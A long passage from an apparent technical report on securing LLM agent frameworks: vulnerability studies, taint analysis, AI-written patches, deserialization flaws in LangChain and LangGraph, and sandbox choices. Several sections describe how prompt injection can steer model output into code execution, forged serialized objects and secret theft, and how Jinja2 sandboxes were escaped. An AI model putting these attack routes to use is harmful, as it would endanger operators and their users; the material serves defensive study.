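Liu and colleagues searched 11 frameworks and found 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed access to arbitrary files. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers. The researchers also tested 51 applications that the flaws might affect and successfully attacked 17, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. These attacks show that flaws in framework code reached products that people were using. The one-third success rate can't be applied to LLM applications in general, because the researchers had selected applications likely to use vulnerable functions.

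By contrast, a broader set of 529 vulnerabilities from 75 LLM projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024, contains only 24 output-validation errors, about 5%. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined the model's role more directly in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities associated with 230 open-source components, and five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each one. They classified 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs and kept the other 116 for their dataset, LiLCVE. An attack needed the model in only 41 of the 116. They also report that the model was a necessary step in 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in another dataset.

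The 41 vulnerabilities were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical. The most common kind, with 20 cases, was the LLMMathChain pattern, in which the application runs code or expressions that the model has written.

These counts probably understate the danger from model output. A vulnerability enters a database only when someone reports it and a vendor or the database accepts it as a flaw, and LangChain's disclosure policy excludes cases where the framework correctly executes a harmful tool call. Ma and colleagues also left out cases with too little evidence that the model was involved. Still, the proportion is low enough that a team shouldn't spend its whole security budget on prompt injection.

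### Langflow

Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, lets users write components in Python, so its server runs code as part of normal operation. An attacker who can reach that function can do serious damage without steering a model, so security depends on who has access to it.

In Langflow versions before 1.3.0, an endpoint for validating code let anyone execute code on the server without logging in. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw in May 2025 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

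More followed in 2026. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, a chain of weaknesses that attackers were already exploiting in August to run code without an account. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported on September 1 that attackers were using another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, to run Python without logging in. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 IP addresses sending requests that matched an attack on a file-reading flaw that exposed the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. None of these attacks requires manipulating a model.

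Some of the flaws were, like the one in LLMMathChain, incompletely repaired. Langflow had an automatic login, on by default, that made every visitor an administrator. A warning in the code said to use it only during development. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that earlier repairs made the login tokens expire sooner but did not stop Langflow from issuing them to anonymous visitors. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed this flaw in October along with another that let outsiders run code. Both scored 9.8. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they affected every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixed them and turned automatic login off by default.

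The same bulletin included a flaw that does involve Langflow's AI features. A user with a low-privileged account could make the built-in assistant generate or submit component code that ran operating-system commands on the server. Requiring a login would not solve this, because the attacker already has an account. Langflow has to apply the user's permissions to code that arrives through the assistant.

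In August, IBM disclosed three flaws in Langflow that allowed code execution. According to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), an outsider could exploit one of them only if the operator had enabled communication between agents and published an agent that required no login. Exploiting the other two required an account.

### Finding the paths in source code

Developers can look for dangerous paths with static taint analysis, which examines source code without running it. The analyser marks certain data as tainted at its source, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports any route to a sink that doesn't pass through a recognized check.

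Zhang, Nian and Zhao built such a tool, Agent Audit, for agents written in Python. It first marks function arguments, incoming web data and the results of model calls as tainted, then builds a graph of how values move through the code. Next, it checks for safeguards such as parameterized queries and lowers its confidence in a finding to a fifth if one is present. Finally, it searches the graph for routes to operations such as *eval*, shell commands and database queries.

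On a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11, with no false alarms. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark themselves, and about half of it consists of exposed credentials and faulty configuration files, which the general scanners mostly don't examine. The result therefore shows the benefit of broader coverage more than the benefit of better taint analysis. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would not trace a model reply that one function passes to another before the reply is run as code.

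Longer routes are difficult to follow because frameworks often call functions indirectly. For example, LangChain may choose a tool at run time by the name in a tool call, so the source code contains no direct call from the agent to the tool. Liu and colleagues' tool, LLMSmith, avoided analysing the full flow of data by starting at functions such as *exec* and working backward through their callers until it reached a function that application developers use. It found 51 of these call chains across the 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. A conventional tool that mapped all the calls found 13 and did not finish on LangChain within 24 hours.

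The researchers checked the chains by hand and could make 44 of them execute arbitrary code. The other seven failed, some because LLMSmith had confused functions with the same name, and others because an attacker could not control the argument that reached the sink. Auto-GPT had a real path from the model to Python, but it ran the code in a container isolated from the host. LLMSmith also missed two of eight indirect calls.

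The model call is a further obstacle because a model has no source code that describes which inputs affect its reply, whereas an analyser can read an ordinary function to find this out. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, explain that the widely used analysers CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's reply as a source of taint, so they miss any attack that passes through it. Marking every reply as tainted can produce too many warnings for developers to investigate.

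PRISM, an alternative to marking everything as tainted, classifies what happens to each input of a model call. The model might copy a customer's email, paraphrase it, reduce it to a score or ignore it, and the reply might be prose, structured data or executable code. PRISM uses 25 labels for these relationships and passes taint on only where the input affects the reply. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported flows that are real with the share of real flows that are reported, was 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for marking everything. PRISM also flagged six known vulnerabilities in the personal assistant OpenClaw and correctly cleared the patched versions.

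PRISM may miss paths that an attacker could exploit, because Xu, Cheng and colleagues created their dataset by inferring plausible values for each input and observing the model's replies. A model may ignore an ordinary delivery note but obey one written by an attacker, and a label based on the ordinary note might not show that.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical limit on such errors. Their tool examines a recorded model call and measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it generates each word. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention, but that very faint attention doesn't rule out an effect, so no attention threshold is completely safe. Sightline therefore sets its threshold from labelled examples. With a target of missing about 1% of real flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6%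 of the false ones, depending on the model.

The limit holds on average for calls that resemble the examples, and an attacker has good reason to write something that doesn't. The same study suggests that in many applications, an analyser could assume every input affects the model's output and raise few false warnings. Across code from 2,103 families of software projects, only 12% to 14% of inputs failed to reach the output. A team protecting a payment tool could reasonably accept the additional warnings.

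Taint analysis also can't determine whether a check is good enough. An analyser might have accepted LangChain's "sanitize" function as a valid check because of its name. In the support agent, a customer's email has to influence the refund function, so a correct analysis will always report a path from one to the other. A programmer still has to decide whether checking the order number, the amount and the customer's identity is enough.

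### Repairing the flaws with AI

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could repair the vulnerabilities in LiLCVE. They combined five repair agents with four models, and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked several variants of the attack and kept the software's normal functions working. The tests used fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, which is appropriate because a good repair should work whatever the model produces.

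On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involve a model, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other flaws in the set. Success varied greatly with the kind of flaw, as the results for OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, the most successful combination, show:

| What the application does with model output | Flaws in LiLCVE | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
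| Runs it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Lets it choose a tool or its arguments | 7 | 2 |
| Displays it as web content | 4 | 1 |
| Parses it or uses it to select a function | 3 | 2 |

This combination repaired 22 of the 41 flaws, or 54%, compared with 56% of the flaws that don't involve a model. Weaker combinations therefore account for much of the large average gap. One of the four models, GPT-4o from 2024, never repaired more than five of the 41, and current models would probably do better than any of the four. The smaller categories also have too few cases to compare precisely. But the correct repairs were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14, which suggests that some of the extra difficulty comes from the flaws themselves.

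Depending on the agent, 27% to 44% of failed patches preserved normal functionality but left an attack working, while 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke legitimate functionality.

A flaw in LlamaIndex, another framework, illustrates the second problem. The application ran model-written SQL in SQLite, a small database engine whose command for attaching another database could create files on the server. The AI's patch rejected queries containing dangerous words, including "attach", so it also blocked harmless queries that used that word as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function the engine calls to check each action a query would perform, which let them block attachment while still allowing ordinary reads.

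ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, sent model-written web content to users' browsers without sanitizing it. An AI tried to fix this by adding protection to the code that normally converts messages. This blocked three versions of the attack, but a fourth got through because messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that code. The developers' fix sanitized content at the point of display, which every message passes through.

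## Stored text that is turned back into framework objects

Model output that never reaches an interpreter can still do damage after the framework saves it and loads it again. The shop's support agent saves every conversation. LangChain's guide *Persistence* explains that an agent may need saved data to continue a conversation, wait for a person's approval, return to an earlier state or recover from a failure. Teams also store prompts so that several applications can use them.

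While the agent runs, each message is a program object of a class such as AIMessage for a model's reply or HumanMessage for a user's text. A database holds only bytes, so the framework has to serialize the object (convert it into bytes or text) to store it, and deserialize it to rebuild the object later. JSON, a common text format, can represent strings, numbers, lists and dictionaries (collections of named values), but it has no built-in way to record that a dictionary used to be an AIMessage.

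When LangChain serializes one of its own objects, it writes a dictionary that contains the reserved key "lc" as a marker, the location of the object's class and the arguments for building it. To rebuild the object, according to the reference page for LangChain's *load*, the loader checks the class against an allow-list and then calls its constructor, the code that sets up a new object.

Ordinary data can contain the same key. A dictionary supplied by a stranger may then look exactly like one that LangChain wrote, and the loader will build an object from it.

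### The missing escape in langchain-core

In December 2025, LangChain disclosed a flaw of this kind in langchain-core, CVE-2025-68664, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the maintainers trace it to the serialization functions *dumps* and *dumpd*. These should have changed ("escaped") any ordinary dictionary with an "lc" key so that the loader would recognise it as data, but they left it unchanged.

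Serializing plain data and then loading it should return the same data. In the affected versions, this failed whenever the data contained a dictionary that had the structure of a serialized LangChain object, because the loader built a new object and returned it in place of the dictionary.

Developers often make it a rule to load only data that their own program has saved, but this gave no protection here because the program's serializer produced the misleading text. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported the flaw, says it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. Researchers tend to look for dangerous code in the loader, whereas this flaw was missing code in the serializer.

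An attacker could reach the flaw through the model. Besides its text, a LangChain message has two fields, *additional_kwargs* and *response_metadata*, which hold dictionaries of extra information about the reply. The maintainers call these fields the most common route of attack, because a prompt injection can influence what the model puts in them. Some of LangChain's functions for streaming an agent's progress then serialized the message and loaded it again internally. The advisory lists 12 affected uses, including message histories, certain caches and prompts downloaded from LangChain's public hub, so a developer could be exposed without calling the loader.

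To use this route, an attacker has to get a suitable structure into a field that holds dictionaries, because a sentence in an email stays a string when LangChain saves and loads it. Neither the advisory nor Cyata's account estimates how often a model would produce such a structure. The severity score reflects the damage a successful attack would do and is little guide to how often attacks would succeed.

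The attacker could also steal credentials. LangChain can save a model's settings with a reference to an API key instead of the key itself, and the loader by default replaced that reference with the value of an environment variable. A forged reference could therefore retrieve any secret the shop had stored in an environment variable, including its payment key. Cyata also found a permitted class that contacted a server when constructed, which could send a secret out even if the attacker never saw the agent's replies.

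Forged objects could have other side effects, such as reading or writing files, but LangChain already restricted loading to classes from a few trusted packages. Cyata did not find a way to run arbitrary code through the loader alone. That would also have required the application to fill in a malicious template.

LangChain fixed the missing escape by making the serializer wrap any plain dictionary that has an "lc" key. The loader removes the wrapper and returns the dictionary as data. Adding a wrapper doesn't help an attacker, because the loader treats its contents as data too. By default, the loader also now accepts only classes from a core list, doesn't read secrets from environment variables and rejects Jinja2 templates.

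Escaping restores the equation above, and the stricter defaults limit the damage if it fails again. Escaping has no effect on text that never passed through the repaired serializer, such as data saved by an older version, which has no wrapper, or text written directly to the shop's database by someone who can leave the wrapper out. LangChain still tells developers never to use the loader on untrusted input.

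LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw, which programmers had carried over with the design from one language to the other. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) rates its severity 8.6 and locates the missing escape in *toJSON*, the method that prepares an object for conversion to text.

### Permitted classes can still do harm

The December repair left two gaps, which LangChain closed in May 2026 (CVE-2026-44843, severity 8.2). According to the maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), some older LangChain functions overrode the stricter default and set the loader to accept every class on its full list, so the default did not protect applications that used those functions. A faulty check on secret references also let some forged dictionaries through unescaped.

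An application was exposed to the first gap only if it accepted structured input such as JSON from outsiders, passed it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed schema, kept the structure in its run data and used one of the older functions. The shop's agent would probably be safe if it passed each email to LangChain as a single string, but a chat page that forwarded whole JSON requests might be exposed.

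One likely consequence is false entries in the conversation history. A forged dictionary could become an AIMessage, which the model would process as its own earlier reply, or a SystemMessage, which carries the developer's authority. Both are simple classes whose constructors have no side effects, so LangChain describes the default allow-list as safe for messages. A class allow-list can block dangerous constructors, but it can't verify that the developer wrote a system message.

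Model settings are harder to protect. A class allow-list doesn't stop an attacker from redirecting model traffic, as in the LangSmith flaw, because the altered address can be in an object of a permitted class. In comments in LangChain's JavaScript code, hosted on the package site unpkg, the programmers advise treating serialized content "as executable configuration rather than plain text".

LangChain deprecated the older functions and plans to make callers specify which classes they expect. If the shop listed only the message classes it uses, the list would exclude model settings.

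Stored prompts created a related problem that didn't involve a marker. Older LangChain functions loaded prompts from configurations that could include the path to a template file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 7.5, that let anyone who could influence a configuration make these functions read other files on the server. The only restriction was file type (text for templates, JSON or YAML for examples), and files of these types often hold settings and sometimes passwords.

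LangChain's repaired `load_prompt` functions reject absolute paths and paths that lead out of a folder unless the developer explicitly allows them, according to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*. LangChain will remove these functions in version 2.0.0. Their replacements don't read files, which is a stronger repair than checking paths because a stored prompt then can't cause a file to be opened.

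### Flaws in LangGraph's saved state

LangGraph, LangChain's library for multi-step agents, saves checkpoints that can contain messages and any other value in the agent's state, including objects of classes that the shop's programmers defined. To rebuild these objects, the loader must handle a much wider range of Python classes than langchain-core does, so a mistake is more likely to let an attacker run code.

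Between November 2025 and June 2026, LangChain disclosed four such flaws. They differ mainly in what an attacker must be able to write:

| Flaw | What the attacker must write | Other conditions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application itself saves in a checkpoint | The serializer falls back to its JSON mode | An allow-list of classes; no more saving in JSON mode |
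| CVE-2026-27794 | Bytes in the cache | The developer has turned caching on and at least one step uses it | The pickle format is off by default |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Bytes in the checkpoint store | The application resumes from saved checkpoints | An optional strict mode with an allow-list |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Bytes in the checkpoint store | The application resumes from saved checkpoints with the default serializer | JSON loading can use only a class's ordinary constructor |

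CVE-2025-64439 is the closest to the langchain-core flaw and required the least access. LangGraph normally saved state in msgpack, a compact binary format, but switched to JSON if msgpack couldn't encode some of the text. In JSON mode, the loader recognised an "lc" marker that could refer to any Python function. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an outside attacker only had to get the application to save suitable data in that mode. The application would run the attacker's code when it next loaded the conversation.

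The cache flaw involved pickle, Python's serialization format. Pickled data can make the loader call functions, so loading it can run code. LangGraph used pickle as a fallback for its cache, which stores the results of earlier steps to avoid repeating them. An attacker needed write access to the cache, for example because several services shared it or its password was weak. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026) notes that caching is off unless a developer enables it.

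To exploit CVE-2026-28277, an attacker needed write access to the checkpoint store. Msgpack lets programmers define additional types, and LangGraph used this feature to record which Python class to rebuild. The loader did not restrict which classes could be rebuilt. LangChain responded with a strict mode that accepts only a small set of harmless types, such as dates and decimal numbers, and the classes declared in the agent's schemas. If the shop's programmers declare an *Order* class as part of the agent's state, LangGraph automatically adds it to the accepted types.

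Strict mode is optional, however, and the maintainers explain in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) that the default setting rebuilds types outside the list and only logs a warning. A team that installs the update without turning on strict mode remains exposed to anyone who can write to its checkpoints. Even with strict mode on, LangGraph may skip the list and log a warning if the storage component doesn't support it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would call for refusal in both cases.

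The default is probably permissive to preserve compatibility. When LangChain narrowed the JSON loader to fix CVE-2026-48775, some checkpoints from before October 2025 stopped loading properly. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), the application receives a plain dictionary where it expects an object. The problem affects only certain old data, but a customer returning to a long-running conversation could encounter it.

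### Whether write access already means disaster

LangChain's maintainers describe CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-48775 as defence-in-depth issues, meaning that fixing them adds protection in case another layer fails. An attacker who can rewrite checkpoints has usually already broken into the database, which in most deployments is itself a serious incident. The maintainers knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out in existing deployments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) lists a score of 6.8, well below that of the langchain-core flaw.

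Yarden Porat, who had reported both that flaw and CVE-2026-28277, showed in *From SQLi to RCE* (June 2026) that an attacker sometimes doesn't need write access to the database. The loader processes whatever the database returns, so an attacker who can falsify a search result doesn't need to change the stored data.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-67644, made this possible. LangGraph can search its saved checkpoints by their metadata, such as a user's name. Its SQLite component inserted the names of the search fields into an SQL command without checking them, so an attacker could use SQL injection to make the search return a forged checkpoint, which LangGraph then loaded. A request to view a conversation's history could therefore run the attacker's code on the server.

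This worked only if the application let outsiders use the history search and choose the field names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) specifies that controlling only the values was not enough. The application also had to use SQLite, or Redis, whose component had a similar flaw. LangChain's *Checkpointing* reference recommends SQLite for demos and small projects and PostgreSQL for production, and LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL.

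The dates also partly support the maintainers' position. Porat's team reported the flaws in November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite component in December and the Redis component in February, then published the msgpack advisory in March. By then the known route was closed for anyone who had installed the updates, and Porat agrees that the December fix broke the chain.

Still, Porat's work weakens the general argument. An attacker needed control over the bytes that reached the loader, so "write access to the store" was too narrow a description. The two protections were also less independent than "defence in depth" suggests, because LangGraph's own search code supplied the bytes that its loader trusted.

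Even genuine write access may give an attacker much less power than control of the server. Suppose the shop has a reporting program that can edit the conversation database but has no payment key. An attacker who takes over that program can read and falsify conversations. If the agent loads those conversations with an unsafe loader, the attacker can also run code in the agent's process and use its payment key, mailbox token and database logins. The flaw matters most to operators who have followed the principle of least privilege, because it gives an attacker little extra access if everything runs under one account.

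### Which repairs remove the confusion

The repairs fall into four groups, including one that some other projects offer:

| Repair | Effect on the confusion between data and objects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping markers | Removes it for data that the repaired serializer wrote | Mistakes in the escaping; bytes from any other writer |
| Allow-listing classes | Narrows it by limiting which objects can result | Harmful arguments or false messages in permitted classes |
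| Data-only format | Removes it, because stored data can't select a class | False values in valid fields |
| Signing stored state | Leaves it in place but rejects bytes that the application didn't sign | Attacker's data that the application saved and signed itself |

With a data-only format, the program chooses which class to build. The shop's code could store each message as a role, a text and a time, and on loading always build the same message class from those three fields. It could then reject an extra "lc" key in the stored data as an unexpected field. However, programmers have to write a conversion for each class they want to save, and frameworks use markers to spare them that work. Other frameworks have made the same trade-off. Apache Burr, for example, takes the name of the module to load from the stored data, and its *Serialization & Deserialization* page describes a security warning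 for developers who don't provide an allow-list.

JSON and msgpack can be data-only formats, but LangGraph extended both with instructions for rebuilding objects. Turning pickle off removed one dangerous format from the cache and left the msgpack loader unchanged, so LangChain had to address the loader separately.

An application can detect tampering by signing its checkpoints. Before saving a checkpoint *m*, it computes a tag *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), where HMAC is a standard function for authenticating messages and *k* is a secret key. On loading, it recomputes the tag and rejects the checkpoint if the two differ. Someone who can write to the database but doesn't have *k* can't produce a valid tag. The check has to come before deserialization, which may run the attacker's code. An agent framework for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, offers such signatures.

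A valid tag proves only that the application saved the data. Checking tags would have stopped the forged search result, because the attacker had no key, but not CVE-2025-68664 or CVE-2025-64439. In both of those, the application itself saved the attacker's dictionary and would have signed it.

An attacker could also replace a checkpoint with an older one whose tag is still valid, perhaps from before the agent recorded a refund. Including the conversation's identifier in *m* prevents swaps between conversations, but detecting an old copy requires a record of which checkpoint is the latest. MAIF's *LangGraph Integration* describes a component that signs each checkpoint and links it to the one before, so a missing or altered entry in the middle can be detected. An attacker could still remove the newest entries unnoticed unless the application keeps the latest link somewhere else.

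LangChain offers encryption for sensitive checkpoints, which hides their contents from someone who reads the database. Encryption detects changes, as signing does, only if the method also authenticates the data and the loader rejects anything that fails the check. In its warning about the default serializer, LangChain's *encrypted* reference page recommends strict mode as the protection against people who can write to the database.

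The shop would do best to start with a data-only format for conversations, because its messages are simple and it doesn't need to store model settings with them. If it keeps LangGraph's checkpoints, it should turn on strict mode and give other programs read-only access to the store. If some of those programs must write to the store, signing becomes worthwhile. With these protections, a customer's email from Monday will be loaded on Thursday only as the text of a HumanMessage, although the model may still follow an instruction in it.

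## Running model-written code in a sandbox

If the model follows the instruction in that email, the shop's Python tool may run code influenced by a stranger. Programmers can prevent other components from accidentally executing model output, but this tool is meant to execute it, so the shop has to limit what the code can access.

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each executable part of an agent a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables and no credentials except those explicitly granted. If the mechanism that enforces these limits has no exploitable flaw, a program inside the sandbox can affect only the resources that the operator has put there or connected. This limits the damage the program can do, but it doesn't control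 how the program uses those resources.

### What the code shares with its host

To open a file or contact another machine, an ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host (the machine they run on) they share with the code inside. This matters because a flaw in a shared part can let the code escape.

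A restricted interpreter shares the most with the application because it runs untrusted code in the same process, blocking certain operations. It doesn't have to start a new process, so it adds little overhead, but code that gets past the checks is already in the process that holds the shop's payment key.

Process limits put the code in a separate process and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, for example, seccomp filters system calls and Landlock restricts access to files. *Sandlock* (2026), which applies such limits to AI agents, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights and run code at close to normal speed. Its designers argue that containers and virtual machines are too heavy for a Python call that may last only 50 milliseconds. The drawback of process limits is that the untrusted code still makes requests directly to the kernel that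 enforces them. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach, also say that a filter works well only when it is closely tailored to one program. A filter that has to suit any program a model might write must allow most of what the kernel offers.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, and can cap the group's memory and computing time, but it shares the host's kernel. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of the memory of one large server.

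gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host. The substitute is an ordinary program, written in the language Go, that reimplements much of Linux. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Other requests do lead gVisor to make host calls, from a short permitted list, but it never passes the program's call straight through. To escape, an attacker would need to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

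How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculation and memory access run at full speed, while programs that make many small system calls slow down considerably. gVisor's *Production guide* lists databases and load balancers among the most affected programs. gVisor (2021) reported that after the Chinese payments company Ant tuned its installation, 70% of its applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. Those figures are old and come from one company's applications, but gVisor barely slows work like the shop's small calculations.

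A virtual machine runs the code on simulated hardware with its own complete kernel. The code and the host share only the physical machine and the software that simulates the hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine that starts quickly because it has few simulated devices. Firecracker is a widely used microVM program. For a machine with two processors and 256 MiB of memory, its specification allows at most 5 MiB of memory beyond what the guest system uses, and at most 125 milliseconds from the start command to the guest's first process.

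Booting is only part of the wait, because the code may also need packages and data. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a set of small snapshots of already started environments, each suited to some of the programs agents write. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing approaches, and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. If all the saving came from start-up, then where the saving was largest, start-up had taken at least 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%, of the total time. Once a sandbox is running, its speed matters much less. In the container experiments, executing code took about 2% of the total time with each of three models, so even doubling the execution time would be hard to notice.

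### Measurements and flaws in sandbox products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one Linux server, using each product's default settings. They recorded how many different system calls the sandbox software made to the host while running a data-analysis script. They also ran 28 tests for leaks of identifying details such as the host's processor model or disk serial number, and counted the flaws published in the two years to May 2026:

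| Product and its isolation software | Kind | Different host system calls | Leaks in 28 tests | Published flaws | Flaws classed as escapes or possible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

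The first two measures closely track how much each sandbox shares with the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years. A sandboxed program can't reach all of them, but a container exposes its host to far more of them than gVisor or a microVM does.

Configuration also matters. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 kernel features that attackers had used to gain privileges or escape from containers. Code could reach five of them in gVisor, seven in E2B, 11 in Daytona and 12 in arrakis. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections, so its result isn't typical of containers. An operator who chose a microVM without checking its settings could be more exposed than expected.

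MicroVMs have flaws too. In 2026 Firecracker's developers disclosed one that let code in the guest write outside its permitted memory, and another in the jailer, the helper program that confines Firecracker on the host. A symbolic link planted on the host could make the jailer overwrite other files there. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class both flaws as escapes or possible escapes because they cross the boundary to the host, but neither disclosure included a demonstration of a full takeover. In May, Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed a memory error, with a severity of 8.9 out of 10, that they said an attacker could develop into a complete escape. libkrun has no published flaws, but this is weak evidence of safety because its developers don't run continuous automated tests for such errors and no academic study has examined it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore left it out of their ranking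 on this measure.

The developers of the isolation software usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on that software can take much longer to include it. When Cloud Hypervisor was repaired in May 2026, arrakis was still using a version it had adopted in February 2025, which can't include the fix. An organization that rents or installs a sandbox should ask how quickly its supplier passes on such updates.

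The comparison assumed one operator running untrusted code on its own machine. It excluded attacks between customers who share hardware, including side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing. gVisor's developers likewise rely on the host's kernel and hardware to defend against side channels.

LangChain sells microVM sandboxes, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that containers are too weak, but the measurements support that argument. In LangChain's *How to Choose the Right Sandbox for Your Agent*, Verma (2026) warns that a product's name is little evidence that it is safe. One example is Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Verma considers Agent Sandbox safe only on a cluster that isolates containers at the kernel level, which most clusters don't do. *Containing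 the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how Kubernetes operators can add that isolation with gVisor or with Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine.

### Jinja2 and restriction inside a process

LangChain can fill in prompts using Jinja2, a template language whose expressions can run commands on a server. A reviewer of Kennedy's langchain-core draft advised treating Jinja2 as dangerous with untrusted input. Jinja2 comes with an optional sandbox that runs inside the application's own process.

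Restriction is difficult here because almost every Python value is an object whose attributes and methods lead to other objects. A template that receives only a customer's name may therefore be able to reach the interpreter's internals through that string's attributes. According to Jinja's *Sandbox*, the sandbox intercepts each attribute access and refuses names that begin with an underscore, along with other known internal attributes. It permits function calls unless a programmer has marked the function as unsafe. Both rules allow whatever they don't exclude, which is the approach that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

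NVIDIA's *Security*, a guide to its Data Designer software, lists four past escapes from Jinja's sandbox, with CVE numbers from 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025. All four used Python's methods for formatting text. After Jinja's developers blocked direct use, researchers got around the block with a closely related method, then an indirect reference and finally a template filter. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*, the last escape let anyone who controlled a template's content run arbitrary Python code until version 3.1.6 fixed it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jinja2 package* also includes a 2024 escape that required control of the template's filename. As of August 2026, GitLab's list showed nothing newer than 2025, but that is weak evidence that no escapes remain, because years also passed between the 2019 and 2024 discoveries.

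LangChain has since blocked Jinja2 templates from accessing any attributes or methods of the objects passed to them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* records that LangChain made this change while fixing a template flaw, CVE-2025-65106. The rule is much stronger than a list of forbidden names because a template can no longer reach one object through another.

NVIDIA restricts templates further in services that accept them from many users. Its software converts the data to plain values before filling in the template, permits only a short list of filters, and rejects nested loops and any template with more than 600 syntax elements. The restricted templates can do little more than insert values into text. Code that escaped these restrictions would still run inside the service's own process, and the shop couldn't apply the same restrictions to its Python tool, because useful calculations need loops, functions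 and libraries. The support agent needs at least a separate process for its Python code, and a separate kernel is safer.

### The agent inside the sandbox or outside it

Developers must also decide whether to sandbox only the model-written code or the whole agent. Harrison Chase, co-founder of LangChain, describes both arrangements in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (2026).

To run the agent inside a sandbox, the shop builds a disk image containing LangChain and the agent's code, then starts the sandbox from that image. The shop's application sends each customer email into the sandbox over the network. The orchestration layer, also in the sandbox, assembles the prompt, calls the model, runs the Python code the model returns and repeats the loop, then sends a reply to the application. Because the orchestration layer calls the model from inside the sandbox, the model's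 API key normally has to be there too.

When the sandbox is used as a tool, the orchestration layer stays on the shop's server and calls the model from there. When the model outputs Python code for a calculation, the server sends the code to the sandbox through the provider's API. The sandbox runs the code and returns the printed result, which the server adds to the message list before calling the model again.

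| Item | Agent inside the sandbox | Sandbox as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code and prompts | In the sandbox, beside the model-written code | On the shop's server |
| Conversation and other agent state | In the sandbox, unless the shop saves it elsewhere | On the shop's server |
| Model API key | In the sandbox, unless a proxy outside adds it | On the shop's server |
| Payment key and database logins | In the sandbox, if the agent's own tools use them directly | On the shop's server |
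| Model-written code | In the sandbox | In the sandbox |

Running the agent inside the sandbox resembles working on a programmer's own computer, and it suits an agent that constantly reads and changes files. It also makes the agent's code and prompts easier to steal, and the developer has to rebuild the image for every update. When the sandbox is a tool that the agent calls, each execution requires a trip across the network, and the delays add up if the agent runs many small pieces of code. But a sandbox crash doesn't destroy the conversation, and the developer pays for the sandbox only while code is running.

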